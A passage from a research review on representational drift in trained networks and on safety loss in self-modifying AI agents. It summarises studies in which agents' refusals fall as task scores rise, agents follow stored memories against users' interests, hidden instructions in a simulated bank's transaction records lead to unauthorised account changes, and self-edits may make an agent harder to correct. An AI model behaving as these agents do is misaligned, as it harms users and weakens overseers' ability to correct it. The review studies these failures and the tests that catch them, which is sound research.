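However, stable behaviour sometimes comes with stable neural activity. Bats that fly fixed routes keep very stable maps of them, and some neurons in monkeys respond to the same faces for months. Researchers also struggle to show that an animal's behaviour and surroundings have stayed exactly the same, so some apparent drift may reflect small changes in what the animal senses or does. Artificial networks avoid this problem because they can be given identical inputs at any point in their training.

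### How noise moves a network along the manifold

*Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, 2023) gives a mathematical account of drift. It studies a larger version of the network above, with $n$ inputs and at least as many hidden units. This network also learns to reproduce its input under a penalty on large weights. It trains on one random example at a time. No single example is fully representative, so each update pushes the weights slightly, even after the network has learned the task. These pushes, called sampling noise, average out to zero.

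A push can move the weights off the solution manifold or along it. Let $\rho_t$ be the distance off the manifold in some direction after $t$ updates. The loss (the error plus the penalty) rises in that direction with curvature $\lambda$, so training pulls the weights back:

$$\rho_{t+1} = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,\rho_t + \text{noise},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. If $\eta\lambda = 0.01$, each push shrinks by 1% per update and half of it is gone after 69 updates. New pushes keep arriving, but old ones fade, so the weights hover near the manifold at a typical distance that doesn't grow.

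Along the manifold, the loss is flat. The curvature is zero, nothing shrinks, and the pushes add up. If $e_i$ is the movement at update $i$, and the movements are independent with an average of zero, then the products of different movements cancel on average and

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(e_1 + \dots + e_t)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}[e_1^2] + \dots + \mathbb{E}[e_t^2] = t\,\sigma^2,$$

where $\sigma$ is the typical size of one movement. The typical distance is therefore $\sigma\sqrt{t}$. It is $10\sigma$ after 100 updates and $20\sigma$ after 400, so it doubles when the time quadruples. This is a random walk. On a manifold of limited size, such as the circle of solutions above, the distance eventually levels off, while the resemblance to the starting point fades away. The walk doesn't depend on any poor decision, unlike the losses of the imperfect agents that Tětek and colleagues studied.

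The sideways movements have a subtle origin. Exactly on the manifold, an update has no component along it. Only when earlier noise has pushed the network slightly off does the next update also move it sideways. This makes the drift very sensitive to the learning rate. For random inputs of equal variance in every direction, half the mean squared angle through which a representation turns per update is

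$$D = \frac{1}{16}\,\frac{\eta^3\gamma^4}{1-\gamma}\,(n-1)(n+2).$$

With one input dimension, $n - 1 = 0$ and sampling noise causes no drift. The two-unit network above has a circle of solutions, but sampling noise never moves it around that circle. This is because once $w$ and $u$ point the same way, every update changes their lengths but not their direction. Noise added directly to the weights would move the network across the whole manifold.

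The formula also shows that this drift can be very slow. One of the simulations used $n = 10$, $\eta = 0.005$ and $\gamma = 0.04$. With these values and random inputs, $D$ is about $2 \times 10^{-12}$, so a representation would need roughly 200 billion updates to turn by about 57 degrees. The model therefore shows that a network can drift while performing well, but not that it will drift far in any practical time. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov expect drift in nonlinear networks too, but they did not study any.

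### A code model over two trillion tokens

*Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) gives the most detailed measurement in a language model. It examines 35 checkpoints of OpenCoder-1.5B, a model that writes code, from 4 billion to 2 trillion tokens of training at a constant learning rate. It follows 169 Python constructs, each a piece of grammar or a built-in name, such as the keyword `for` or the function `len`. A construct's "carriers" are the 5% of the model's 147,456 neurons that respond most strongly to it, compared with the same word in another role, for example inside a comment.

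Sixteen of the constructs sometimes determine what comes next, as when a `for` statement requires a colon, so Wilam could measure how well the model predicted the next token at those points. The loss there reached its minimum within the first 4% of training. For the rest of training, 20 of the 24 series of measurements stayed flat and four rose.

For all 169 constructs, the set of carriers was still changing at the last checkpoint. Some of the apparent change is measurement noise, since two batches of prompts at the same checkpoint give sets of carriers that differ by 16%. But over 20,000 to 30,000 steps near the end of training, the change beyond this noise was about 30% of the set.

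Wilam also removed the carriers to check that the model was using them. The table shows how much more this raised the loss at the predictable points than removing a random set of the same size did.

| Carriers removed | Stage of training | Extra loss (nats) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current set | 4 billion tokens | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.14 |
| Current set | 84 billion tokens | 0.25 | 0.03 to 0.66 |
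| Current set | 2 trillion tokens | 0.40 | 0.10 to 0.70 |
| Set from 84 billion tokens | 2 trillion tokens | 0.14 | −0.01 to 0.42 |

An extra loss of 0.40 nats means the probability of the correct token falls by about a third. The model therefore came to depend more on its current carriers while its performance stayed flat. By the end, Wilam could not distinguish the effect of removing the neurons that had been carriers at 84 billion tokens from the effect of removing random neurons. Only 14% of them were still carriers, so an auditor relying on the old list would mostly have watched the wrong neurons. With so few constructs, the old set may still have had some effect, but in a direct comparison its effect was 0.28 nats weaker than the current set's.

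The finding that nothing settled depends on the method being able to detect settling, so Wilam tested the method by inserting artificial settling into the measured data. It detected more than 99% of abrupt cases at every point in training tried, from 84 billion to 1.5 trillion tokens. It detected gradual cases at the same rate up to 500 billion tokens, but missed all of them at 1 and 1.5 trillion. It raised no false alarms in 338 series with nothing inserted. The carriers could therefore have begun to settle gradually late in training without the method detecting it.

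The result went against Wilam's prediction that the carriers would settle. However, Wilam changed the rule for detecting settling after seeing the data. Under the original rule, about a dozen constructs appeared to settle near the end, where the available checkpoints were closer together and therefore looked more alike. The correction seems justified, and the test with inserted settling used the corrected rule.

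The steady performance applies only to these 16 constructs, and in most cases only to the points where grammar largely determines the next token. The model was still getting better at predicting code in general, so noise alone does not explain the changes in its internals.

### Signs that the drift is confined

Other measurements in the same study show that change in the carriers is constrained and slows during training. Between checkpoints 50,000 to 100,000 steps apart, turnover beyond noise fell from 53% to 35% of the set, even though the learning rate did not change.

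Neurons that leave a set also tend to come back. They returned at a later checkpoint after 57% of about 18 million departures, compared with 17% for similar neurons that were outside the set at the same time. The median absence was 10,000 steps. Even so, the old sets did not re-form. For 167 of the 169 constructs, the set at each checkpoint most resembled the one immediately before or after it. A fairly stable pool of neurons seems able to carry each construct, with different members doing so at different times.

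The weights were also confined, at least in the one layer that Wilam measured. If successive updates were independent, a weight would move about $\eta\sqrt{t}$ in $t$ steps. Over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, the weights moved 65% of that distance early in training and 30% late in training, so the updates were partly cancelling each other, and more so late in training.

Simple diffusion along a solution manifold doesn't fit these results well. It predicts a constant drift speed at a constant learning rate. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's theory also predicts slower drift for inputs that the network sees often, but Wilam found no such relation. Wilam considers another explanation best supported, in which many sets of neurons can do the same job and training moves among them within a region that gradually tightens. It is not known why the region tightens. Wilam proposes training one model twice on the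 same data, once with a constant learning rate and once with a falling one, to separate the effect of the learning rate from that of having less left to learn.

The internals can also look more or less stable depending on what one measures. Wilam cites work by Yao and colleagues on how models make verbs agree with their subjects. The components that pass along information about agreement kept changing after accuracy had settled, but the number of neurons involved shrank from 555 to a few dozen, and those neurons then stayed largely the same. A small core may therefore be stable even when a set of more than 7,000 neurons is not.

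Later training can also move representations a long way. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) put a model through seven rounds of updates with each of three methods. More than 96% of the squared drift came from representations changing direction rather than length. The method that moved the representations of maths questions furthest also improved the model's predictions on maths the most. It moved them by 97% of their original length, which is a turn of nearly 60 degrees if length stays roughly constant. The experiment used only one random seed, but it is a clear case of internals moving far while performance improved.

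### How far reinforcement learning moves a model

Reinforcement learning is closer to self-modification than pretraining is, because the model learns from its own attempts. It seems to change a model less than the main alternative, supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate answers from another source. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two methods on three language tasks and one robot task. When both reached similar performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved much more of the model's earlier abilities.

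The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and the fine-tuned model on the new task, which measures how much the model's behaviour on that task had changed. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. Reinforcement learning tended to find solutions with a low divergence, a tendency Shenfeld and colleagues named "RL's Razor".

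A small example shows why. Suppose a model gives a correct answer in wording A 60% of the time, a correct answer in wording B 20% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. Reinforcement learning samples these answers and reinforces the correct ones, which in the simplest case gives 75% A and 25% B. This distribution's divergence from the original is $\ln(1/0.8) \approx 0.22$, the smallest possible for a model that is always correct. If a teacher's answers all used wording B, supervised fine-tuning would push the model towards 100% B. At 100% B it would be just as accurate, but its divergence from the original would be $\ln(1/0.2) \approx 1.61$.

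This is the best evidence that something can hold a system near its starting point as it improves. But the training method is what holds it there, since either model would pass an accuracy test. The method also keeps the system's behaviour close to where it started, but not necessarily its internals. In the image experiment, measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting. Large changes to the weights sometimes caused no forgetting, and small ones sometimes did.

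Researchers disagree about how far the weights themselves move. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that reinforcement learning mainly changes a small, consistent part of the network and leaves the rest almost untouched. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a more careful measure and found that 36% to 92% of the stored weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning.

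Much of this apparent stillness comes from rounding. Many models store weights in bfloat16, a number format so coarse that the next value above 1 is about 1.008, and smaller changes can be rounded away. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in a more precise format, the model performed identically, but the updates were no longer sparse. The result also depends on the threshold for counting a weight as changed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) measured two large models after reinforcement learning and found no weight that had moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the weights in its group, although many had moved slightly.

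Zhu and colleagues also found that different training runs tended to change the same weights, mostly in directions where the loss has little curvature. Rotating parts of the network without changing its function removed this overlap. So further training can change different weights in two models that behave identically, if their internals differed at the start.

### A sequence of tasks

A self-modifying system would learn many things in succession, and staying close to the original on each new task may not be enough to preserve what it learned earlier. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026), Luo, Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on five image-and-text tasks, one after another. With the best of the existing reinforcement learning methods they tried, accuracy averaged 70.07% when they tested each task immediately after training on it, but fell to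 55.93% by the end of the sequence. With supervised fine-tuning, it fell from 62.77% to 40.30%.

Luo and colleagues attribute this to where the divergence is measured. They prove that the drop in average reward on an old task is at most

$$B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\bar D},$$

where $B$ is the range of the reward, $H$ is the maximum number of tokens in a response, and $\bar D$ is the average divergence per token on questions from the old task. For a reward between 0 and 1 and responses of up to 100 tokens, a divergence of 0.0001 guarantees a drop of no more than about 7 percentage points. A small divergence on the new task gives no such guarantee unless the tasks are similar. In their experiments, penalising divergence on the current task made the model worse at learning new tasks without reliably preserving old ones.

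They did much better by discouraging further changes to the weights that earlier tasks had moved most, which kept the final average at 67.32%. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave only 56.15%, so the choice of weights matters more than the number protected.

Even the size of a shift in a model's behaviour can be a poor guide to what the model has lost. In a small experiment, *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) compared two models whose outputs had drifted by almost the same amount, 0.01093 and 0.01092, yet one retained 83% of its earlier performance and the other 95%.

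### Reasoning that nobody scores

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often reward only the answer. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that this puts no limit on how far the reasoning can drift from ordinary human language. Supervised fine-tuning does limit this drift, because the model learns to imitate fixed texts that include the reasoning.

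The proof shows that the reward permits drift, but not that training will produce it. The measure of drift also counts changes that leave a model's explanations readable. A model that always gave the same clear English explanation would count as having drifted enormously, because it would assign almost no probability to the other explanations a person might write.

The experiments test readability more directly. Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on school-level maths problems, then had other models guess each answer from part of the reasoning, without seeing the question. For Llama and Gemma, the reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. For Qwen, there was almost no difference. Before training, Qwen could already solve about 61% of the problems, counting its first answer as well as its last, while Llama could solve about 8%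 and Gemma 3%.

Sullivan and Koller suggest that this reconciles their theorem with RL's Razor. A model that can already do a task only needs to make its good answers more likely, so it stays close to the original model. But if it has to discover a new way of reasoning, there is no nearby solution, and its language can change along with its method if nobody scores the reasoning. Separate runs of Llama and Gemma were also harder for each other to read, so they had drifted in different directions. Three small models and one set of problems are weak evidence for a general rule, but the explanation is plausible. If it is right, the agents that learn the most new things will also drift the most.

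### From training to self-modification

None of these models modified itself. Engineers chose the data, rewards and learning rates, and the models did not select which changes to keep. The studies of OpenCoder and of reinforcement learning also examine changes to weights, while most agents that modify themselves today edit their instructions, memory and tools.

The central point about equivalent states applies to text at least as strongly as to weights. The hypothetical coding agent's test suite contains no security patch with missing monitoring data, so an instruction file will pass whether or not it requires confirmation for such a patch. Countless rewordings of either version will pass too. In training, the loss pulls a network back only in directions that affect the loss. Similarly, a test gate blocks only edits that lower the score, and it doesn't reverse neutral edits that have already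 passed.

The random walk model applies less well to the coding agent. OpenCoder went through nearly half a million small updates, whereas the coding agent made 200 edits, any of which could replace a whole file. A random walk also assumes independent steps that average zero, but the agent proposes each edit for a reason, and a recurring reason, such as complaints about slow fixes, pushes many edits in the same direction. The square-root law may therefore greatly underestimate how far a self-modifying agent drifts.

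The mechanisms that slow drift in training may also be missing when an agent modifies itself. A penalty on large weights doesn't affect a memory file. RL's Razor slows drift because the model samples its own answers and shifts their probabilities gradually, but an agent that rewrites its instructions in one step lacks this constraint. An agent that trains its own weights by reinforcement learning would have it, but Luo and colleagues' results suggest that it weakens over a sequence of different tasks.

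The drift in OpenCoder may be harmless in itself. At the three trained checkpoints where Wilam tested this, a simple classifier could detect from the model's activity whether a construct was present, with a median accuracy of 99.8% to 99.9%. The model may have been doing much the same computation with different neurons. But the coding agent lost a rule that would have changed what it did outside its tests. Either kind of change can occur while the score stays steady, so the score doesn't show which one has happened.

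## Does hidden change matter while results hold?

A hidden change may do no harm if the system still works as well as before. For instance, it isn't clear that anyone would have benefited if OpenCoder had kept using the same neurons for each Python construct.

Even while results hold, a hidden change can do harm by altering what the system does in situations its tests leave out, as happened with the hypothetical coding agent, or by making the system harder to correct later. If a change does neither, the sceptic is right that it does not harm its users.

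### What selection leaves free

Let $s$ be a property that the test score leaves out, such as how often the agent asks a human before a risky patch. Let $K$ be 1 if a test gate keeps an edit and 0 if it rejects it. Among the edits it keeps, the average change in $s$ is

$$\mathbb E[\Delta s \mid K=1] = \mathbb E[\Delta s] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\Delta s, K)}{\Pr(K=1)}.$$

The first term is the average effect of all the edits the agent proposes, and the second is the effect of choosing among them. Suppose half the proposals lower the rate of asking by one percentage point and half raise it by one, which makes the first term zero. Asking takes time and the tests slightly reward speed, so the gate keeps 60% of the edits that reduce asking and 40% of those that increase it. The average kept edit then lowers the rate by 0.2 points, and 200 kept edits lower it by about 40 points.

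If asking had no effect on test scores, its rate would have no trend, but it would still typically move by about 14 points over 200 edits by chance. If asking raised scores, the rate would rise. Selection on utility therefore doesn't always make a system less safe, but it lets unmeasured properties change, and those correlated with the score tend to change in whichever direction raises it.

Chen and colleagues similarly warn that selection can retain unsafe updates if it omits relevant constraints. They add that utility and safety do not necessarily conflict. Experiments are needed to determine whether safety improves or worsens in practice.

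### Safety can fall while task scores rise

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for harmful side effects of self-modification, which they call "misevolution", along four routes: the model's weights, memory, tools and workflow.

For the first route, they examined four Qwen2.5 models that had trained themselves with Absolute Zero, a method in which a model invents coding problems and learns by solving them. For the second, a coding agent called SE-Agent worked through 50 software tasks three times and saved the strategies it learned in its memory. For the workflow route, a program called AFlow spent 20 rounds rearranging the steps of a coding system, and the team tested the highest-scoring arrangement. They then gave each system harmful requests, such as instructions to write malware, and compared its responses with the original's.

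| What changed | Task score | Safety measure | Safety before | Safety after | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (Absolute Zero, 7B base model) | 64.8% to 74.4% | Safe responses | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory (SE-Agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B) | 46.0% to 60.0% | Refusals | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow (AFlow, Qwen2.5-72B) | 81.6% to 93.3% | Refusals | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The fall in the first row is 18 of 400 prompts, which could be chance on its own. But all four self-trained models became less safe on all three general safety benchmarks. The two coding models also nearly stopped refusing to write malware. Their refusals fell from 31.3% to 0.6% in one and from 32.5% to 5.0% in the other.

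The problems that one of these coding models set itself contained nothing harmful, but its safe responses fell from 70.5% to 63.5% after reinforcement learning. When Shao and colleagues instead trained the original model to imitate the correct solutions from that run, safe responses fell further, to 52.25%. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning keeps a model's behaviour closer to the original.

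The evolved workflow also looked harmless. It generated three answers and selected one, but the selection step favoured more detailed answers. When the request was for malware, it selected a version that contacted an attacker's server over one that only printed a message.

The evidence on tools is weaker. Across eight models, agents that built a tool for one task and then faced a similar but riskier task acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. But the study didn't compare them with agents that hadn't built tools, so the result shows that the practice is risky but not that it made the agents worse.

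A second memory experiment used records that the team had mostly written by hand, showing which past actions had pleased customers. In one run, GPT-5 followed these records against the interests of the user or the business in 14 of 40 cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 39. None of the models did so without the records. In a separate simulation, a customer-service agent built up its own memory. Its behaviour stayed stable until a customer rated it highly for an unjustified refund, and by round 60 its safety had collapsed.

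The repairs were simple but only partly worked. Extra safety training recovered about 72% of what the first model had lost. Telling SE-Agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules recovered 28% of its lost refusals and left its score on the software tasks unchanged. Adding a safety instruction to the step that chose among answers recovered 24% of the workflow's lost refusals.

### Why harmless experience can have this effect

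Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested whether a longer prompt distracts the model from its safety training, using agents that had stored memories only from harmless tasks. Across seven models and three benchmarks, the agents carried out more harmful requests with these memories than without them in every comparison.

The team then replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. On a benchmark of harmful browser tasks, GPT-4o carried out 37% of the requests with neither, 51% with the memories and 38% with the extra instructions. The other four models also stayed within three percentage points of their original rates when given the extra instructions. So the content of the memories mattered rather than their length.

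Zhao and colleagues attribute the effect to the agents' records of completed tasks, which show how to act but rarely when to stop. When they added memories of refusing harmful requests, the agents became safer but completed fewer ordinary tasks. However, some of the apparent loss of safety was a gain in competence. In up to 39% of the cases they examined, depending on the model and benchmark, the memory had mainly helped the agent format its output correctly, so it could finish a harmful task that it had previously tried and failed to complete.

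Newer models show the same pattern. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested personal assistants built on Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna. Each assistant could rewrite its instructions, memory procedures or tools while doing ordinary tasks, and was then given new tasks that it could complete safely. Assistants that had modified themselves completed 47.2% of these tasks, compared with 35.7% for unmodified copies. The modified assistants also failed on safety in 316 of 720 tests, while the unmodified copies had no safety failures.

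The zero is misleading, because a search procedure had rewritten the tests to find cases where the modified assistant failed and the unmodified one did not. Across all the tests that the search tried, the modified assistants failed 1,105 of 3,435 (32%) and the unmodified ones 833 (24%). Even this comparison probably exaggerates the difference, for the same reason. In one of the failures, a modified assistant built a tool that hid private information only if the user requested it, when hiding it had previously been the default.

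### An agent that meets more attacks

A system can also become less safe without becoming more willing to do harm. Li and Zhu (2026), in *Auditing Self-Evolution in Financial Agents*, show how this can happen in a simulated bank. Their agent pays bills and answers questions about accounts, and an attacker hides instructions in text the agent may read, such as the description of a past transaction.

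The agent learned from ordinary banking tasks by three methods. SkillOpt writes a document of advice, ReasoningBank stores lessons from earlier successes and failures, and Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) stores reusable procedures. Li and Zhu repeated the process three times, calling each repetition a lineage, and tested the results on 135 ordinary cases and about 400 attacked ones for each method.

| Measure | Original | SkillOpt | ReasoningBank | AWM, adapted |
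|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks done correctly | 74.1% | 83.7% | 85.9% | 75.6% |
| Attacked runs in which the agent read the attacker's text | 82.0% | 94.3% | 80.2% | 90.9% |
| Attack success once the agent had read it | 60.5% | 56.2% | 59.1% | 63.3% |
| Attack success overall | 49.6% | 53.0% | 47.4% | 57.5% |
| Attacked runs with an unauthorised change to an account | 58.3% | 68.5% | 59.5% | 71.4% |

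Attacks succeeded only when the agent read the attacker's text, so the overall success rate is the product of the two rows above it. For SkillOpt, this is $0.943 \times 0.562 = 0.530$. If the agent had read the text only as often as before, its lower susceptibility would have cut the success rate to $0.820 \times 0.562 = 0.461$. The rate rose because the agent read the attacker's text more often.

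The likely reason is that SkillOpt's advice to the agent included inspecting transaction histories and referenced files before acting. This advice is sensible and may well have helped with ordinary tasks, but the attacker's instructions were in those same records. The agent did read such records more often, but Li and Zhu did not remove individual pieces of advice to confirm the explanation.

For SkillOpt, ordinary performance, contact with the attacker's text and unauthorised changes rose in all three lineages. Overall attack success fell by 7.4 percentage points in one lineage and rose by 7.3 and 10.4 in the others, so the average rise of 3.4 points is much less certain. The rise in unauthorised changes also varied widely, from 0.7 to 17.8 points. With only three lineages, whether a measure rose or fell is more informative than the size of the change.

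The last column comes closest to the sceptic's case of steady results. AWM's procedures at first contained formatting that this agent could not execute, and it used no tools in 70% of runs. Attacks succeeded only 19.5% of the time because the agent was doing so little. After Li and Zhu removed the formatting tags, it handled 102 of the 135 ordinary cases correctly, against 100 for the original. Eighteen cases had gone from wrong to right and 16 from right to wrong, though some of these reversals were probably noise. Unauthorised changes under attack had risen by 13 points. Li and Zhu added this version after seeing the first results, so the evidence is only suggestive.

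The ReasoningBank results support the sceptic's view that learning from experience doesn't have to increase exposure, at least with this bank. ReasoningBank improved ordinary performance more than SkillOpt did, and attack success fell slightly in all three lineages. The audit used one main model, one round of learning and no defence against hidden instructions. A check on a second model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, could not settle whether the effect is general, because that model read the attacker's text in every attacked run even without SkillOpt's advice.

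### A system that is harder to correct

Even a system that behaves well everywhere today may have become harder to change. In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang and colleagues call a self-modifying agent "teachable" if, after any sequence of changes it is allowed to make, it can still take in and act on new information from people, such as corrections, revised rules and new goals.

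The correction has to generalise to similar cases. If the auditor tells the coding agent that it should have asked before installing a particular patch, a teachable agent starts asking before installing similar ones. A less teachable agent might only record an exception for that patch, and a test that repeated the auditor's example would not distinguish the two.

Wang and colleagues describe three ways an agent could lose this ability. It could lose the concepts it needs to represent the correction, give corrections less weight when it learns, or adopt a rule that rejects edits that would make it easier to correct. They suggest that such changes can increase an agent's utility, because corrections sometimes reduce the reward it collects. An agent with frozen weights could also become harder to correct, for instance by writing a note that feedback from auditors rarely applies to urgent work.

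Their experiment tests a much simpler idea. They trained two versions of a small classifier on artificial data, one for a fixed number of updates and the other for 2.4 times as many. They then gave both the same limited correction and measured how much each version's accuracy improved on related examples not included in the correction.

| Measure | Stopped at the budget | Trained further |
|---|---|---|
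| Accuracy on familiar data | 0.917 ± 0.004 | 0.915 ± 0.005 |
| Accuracy on shifted data | 0.369 ± 0.058 | 0.370 ± 0.053 |
| Generalisation gap (test loss minus training loss) | 0.030 ± 0.034 | 0.058 ± 0.037 |
| Accuracy gained from the correction | 0.0050 ± 0.0039 | 0.0044 ± 0.0033 |

Accuracy hardly changed. The generalisation gap nearly doubled, but the increase of 0.028 is smaller than either of its error bars. The gain from the correction fell by 11.8%, or 0.0006, and its error bars are more than five times as large as that drop. A run-by-run comparison might still reveal a consistent difference, but these averages don't establish one. The correction also added only about half a percentage point of accuracy to either version.

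The classifier did not modify itself either. It only trained for longer, and a growing gap between training and test loss is a common sign of overfitting. Wang and colleagues present the study as a toy illustration, and it is more useful as a possible way to measure teachability than as evidence that self-modification reduces it.

The general worry has better support. Wang and colleagues cite research on "loss of plasticity", in which neural networks that keep training on new data gradually become worse at learning. The capacity theorem also supports it, since an agent with no limit on the models it can reach loses its learning guarantee. Neither result shows that today's self-editing agents resist correction while their scores hold steady.

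### Harmless drift and better tests

Some of the drift in these experiments was an improvement. In Das and colleagues' search, 242 tests were failed only by the unmodified assistant and 514 only by the modified one. One of the agents that Shao and colleagues studied, which operates a computer by itself, became less safe overall, but its unsafe completions in tasks involving captchas fell from 44.4% to 12.5%.

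The original version of a system is not a reliable standard of safety either, and a rule that kept it unchanged would preserve any faults it had. The banking agent allowed unauthorised changes in 58.3% of attacked runs before it had learned anything, and AFlow's starting workflow refused only 36.3% of requests for malware.

The sceptic can also reply that researchers found each of these problems by running a test, so developers could add those tests to the gate.

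The best support for this reply comes from Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026). In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, they studied agents that save successful procedures as reusable skills, and planted harmful tasks among the ordinary ones. In one example, a user asks for a script that automatically sends private settings files to an outside address, and the agent saves it as the standard setup. A later user who asks only for the standard setup gets the same leak. Of 21 combinations of agent and learning method, 15 performed better on ordinary tasks and 17 completed more of the harmful ones.

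The team then added one check when the agent saved a skill and another when it reused one. In new sessions containing only ordinary requests, harmful outcomes fell from 21.3% to 4.0%. Performance on ordinary tasks stayed within 0.4 points of its previous level during learning but fell in the new sessions. A less strict version of the checks kept performance in the new sessions within 1.3 points and still reduced harmful outcomes by 16 points. That is a large reduction in harm for a small loss in performance, although an attacker's planted tasks are easier to anticipate than an agent's own well-meant shortcuts.

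Monitoring an agent's reasoning also helps, but less consistently. A monitor built by Das and colleagues caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of harmful outputs when the agent had changed its instructions or memory, but only 54.8% when the agent had changed its tools. A faulty tool can do harm even when the agent's reasoning looks harmless.

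Better tests would therefore catch much of the harm described here, and developers should use them. But developers still have to choose what to measure. In the bank, a test that measured only how the agent responded to hidden instructions after reading them would have shown that SkillOpt made it safer. Li and Zhu could explain why more attacks succeeded only because they also counted how often the agent read those instructions.

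Fixed systems also have undiscovered faults, but those faults don't change, whereas a self-modifying agent can lose a good property with any edit.

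## Does undoing a visible change restore the old behaviour?

Reversing an edit that cost a self-modifying agent a good property can fail to restore that property. The agent has kept working in the meantime, and what it stored may still carry the edit's effects. In two small experiments by Tallam, most of a behavioural change remained after the agent got its original self-description back. This evidence is weaker than the reported numbers make it look, but other studies confirm that the effects of a stored item often outlast its deletion, because few systems track everything derived from it.

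### The ratchet

Suppose an edit changes the coding agent's instructions from "be careful" to "be quick". For a month the agent works quickly and saves notes about which unconfirmed patches went well and which users were pleased. Someone then restores the old instructions. The agent now reads an instruction to be careful, followed by a month of notes about quick work that succeeded.

Tallam calls this a ratchet. The longer an edit stays in place, the more of the system adapts to it and the less effect reversing it has, so slow review is itself a risk.

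The ratchet is part of Tallam's "layered mutability" framework, published in April 2026 and revised in May. Its five layers run from pretraining to changes in the weights during use. People can read a self-description, compare it with an earlier version and restore it. They can also read the agent's memory, but the text doesn't tell them how strongly a note will affect a later decision. Changes to weights show up only in behaviour. If $O(x)$ is what overseers can see of a state $x$, the drift they observe is

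$$D_{\text{obs}}(t_0,t_1) = d_O\big(O(x_{t_0}), O(x_{t_1})\big).$$

Restoring the self-description may bring this close to zero while the total drift $D$, summed over all five layers, stays high.

The framework also scores how hard each layer is to govern:

$$g_\ell = \frac{\mu_\ell\, c_\ell\,(1-r_\ell)}{o_\ell + \varepsilon}.$$

Here $\mu_\ell$ is how often layer $\ell$ changes, $c_\ell$ how strongly it affects later behaviour, $r_\ell$ how easily people can reverse it and $o_\ell$ how easily they can observe it, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The small constant $\varepsilon$, set to 0.05, keeps the score finite. For memory, Tallam uses 0.70, 0.80, 0.35 and 0.55, which gives

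$$g = \frac{0.70 \times 0.80 \times 0.65}{0.60} \approx 0.61.$$

The self-description changes most often but scores only 0.02, because it is easy to see and reverse. Changes to weights score 0.90.

These values are illustrative, as Tallam says, and the ranking depends on them. If good version control raised the reversibility of memory from 0.35 to 0.95, memory's score would fall to about 0.05. The formula is useful as a list of what makes a layer hard to govern, and it gives some support to the view that change is acceptable when people can trace and undo it.

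The hysteresis ratio measures how much drift a reversal leaves behind. If $R(x)$ is the state after someone restores some layers and leaves the others alone, then

$$H = \frac{D\big(x_{t_0}, R(x_{t_1})\big)}{D(x_{t_0}, x_{t_1}) + \varepsilon}.$$

A value of 0 means the reversal restored everything, and a value near 1 means it restored almost nothing. Konduru's recoverability factor uses the opposite scale, where 1 means full recovery. Nobody can yet measure $D$ across all five layers, so Tallam estimates the ratio experimentally from behaviour.

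### A careful agent told to be decisive

The first experiment used gpt-4.1-mini with two self-descriptions: an original that called for careful answers that were open about uncertainty, and an edited version that called for short, decisive answers with few caveats. While the edited description was active, the agent received messages from a user who valued speed and chose which of them to store in memory. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memory.

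Each version answered five tasks, including one about a security patch with incomplete monitoring data. A second model, gpt-4.1, scored the answers from 1 to 7.

| Version | Decisive style | Bias towards action | Thoroughness | Awareness of uncertainty | Fit with current self-description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | 7.0 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
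| Edited, with memory | 7.0 | 6.4 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Restored, memory kept | 5.4 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

The score for decisive style rose from 2.0 to 7.0 and fell back only to 5.4, so the ratio is $(5.4-2.0)/(7.0-2.0) = 0.68$. The same calculation gives 0.65 for bias towards action and 0.94 for both thoroughness and awareness of uncertainty. The last column would worry an auditor most, because someone who read only the restored self-description would expect a careful agent and get a fairly hasty one.

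Five tasks and one judge are limited evidence, and Tallam calls the result preliminary. A bigger problem is that the user had explicitly asked the agent to remember that speed mattered more than completeness. An agent with the original self-description might have stored the same request and become just as decisive, but the experiment did not test this. It therefore shows that memory can outweigh a restored self-description, but not that the edit shaped the memory, which the ratchet requires. The user might even consider the persistent behaviour correct, having asked for it.

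### Two model families and no judge

The second experiment replaced the judge with measures of distance between texts. It used GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, with the same four versions, ten tasks and three random seeds, for 240 answers. The main measure was embedding distance. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two lists. Tallam compared every answer with the original version's answer to the same task.

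| | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, edited | 0.153 | 0.130 |
| Distance, edited with memory | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Distance, restored with memory kept | 0.149 | 0.145 |
| Average hysteresis ratio | 0.784 | 0.796 |
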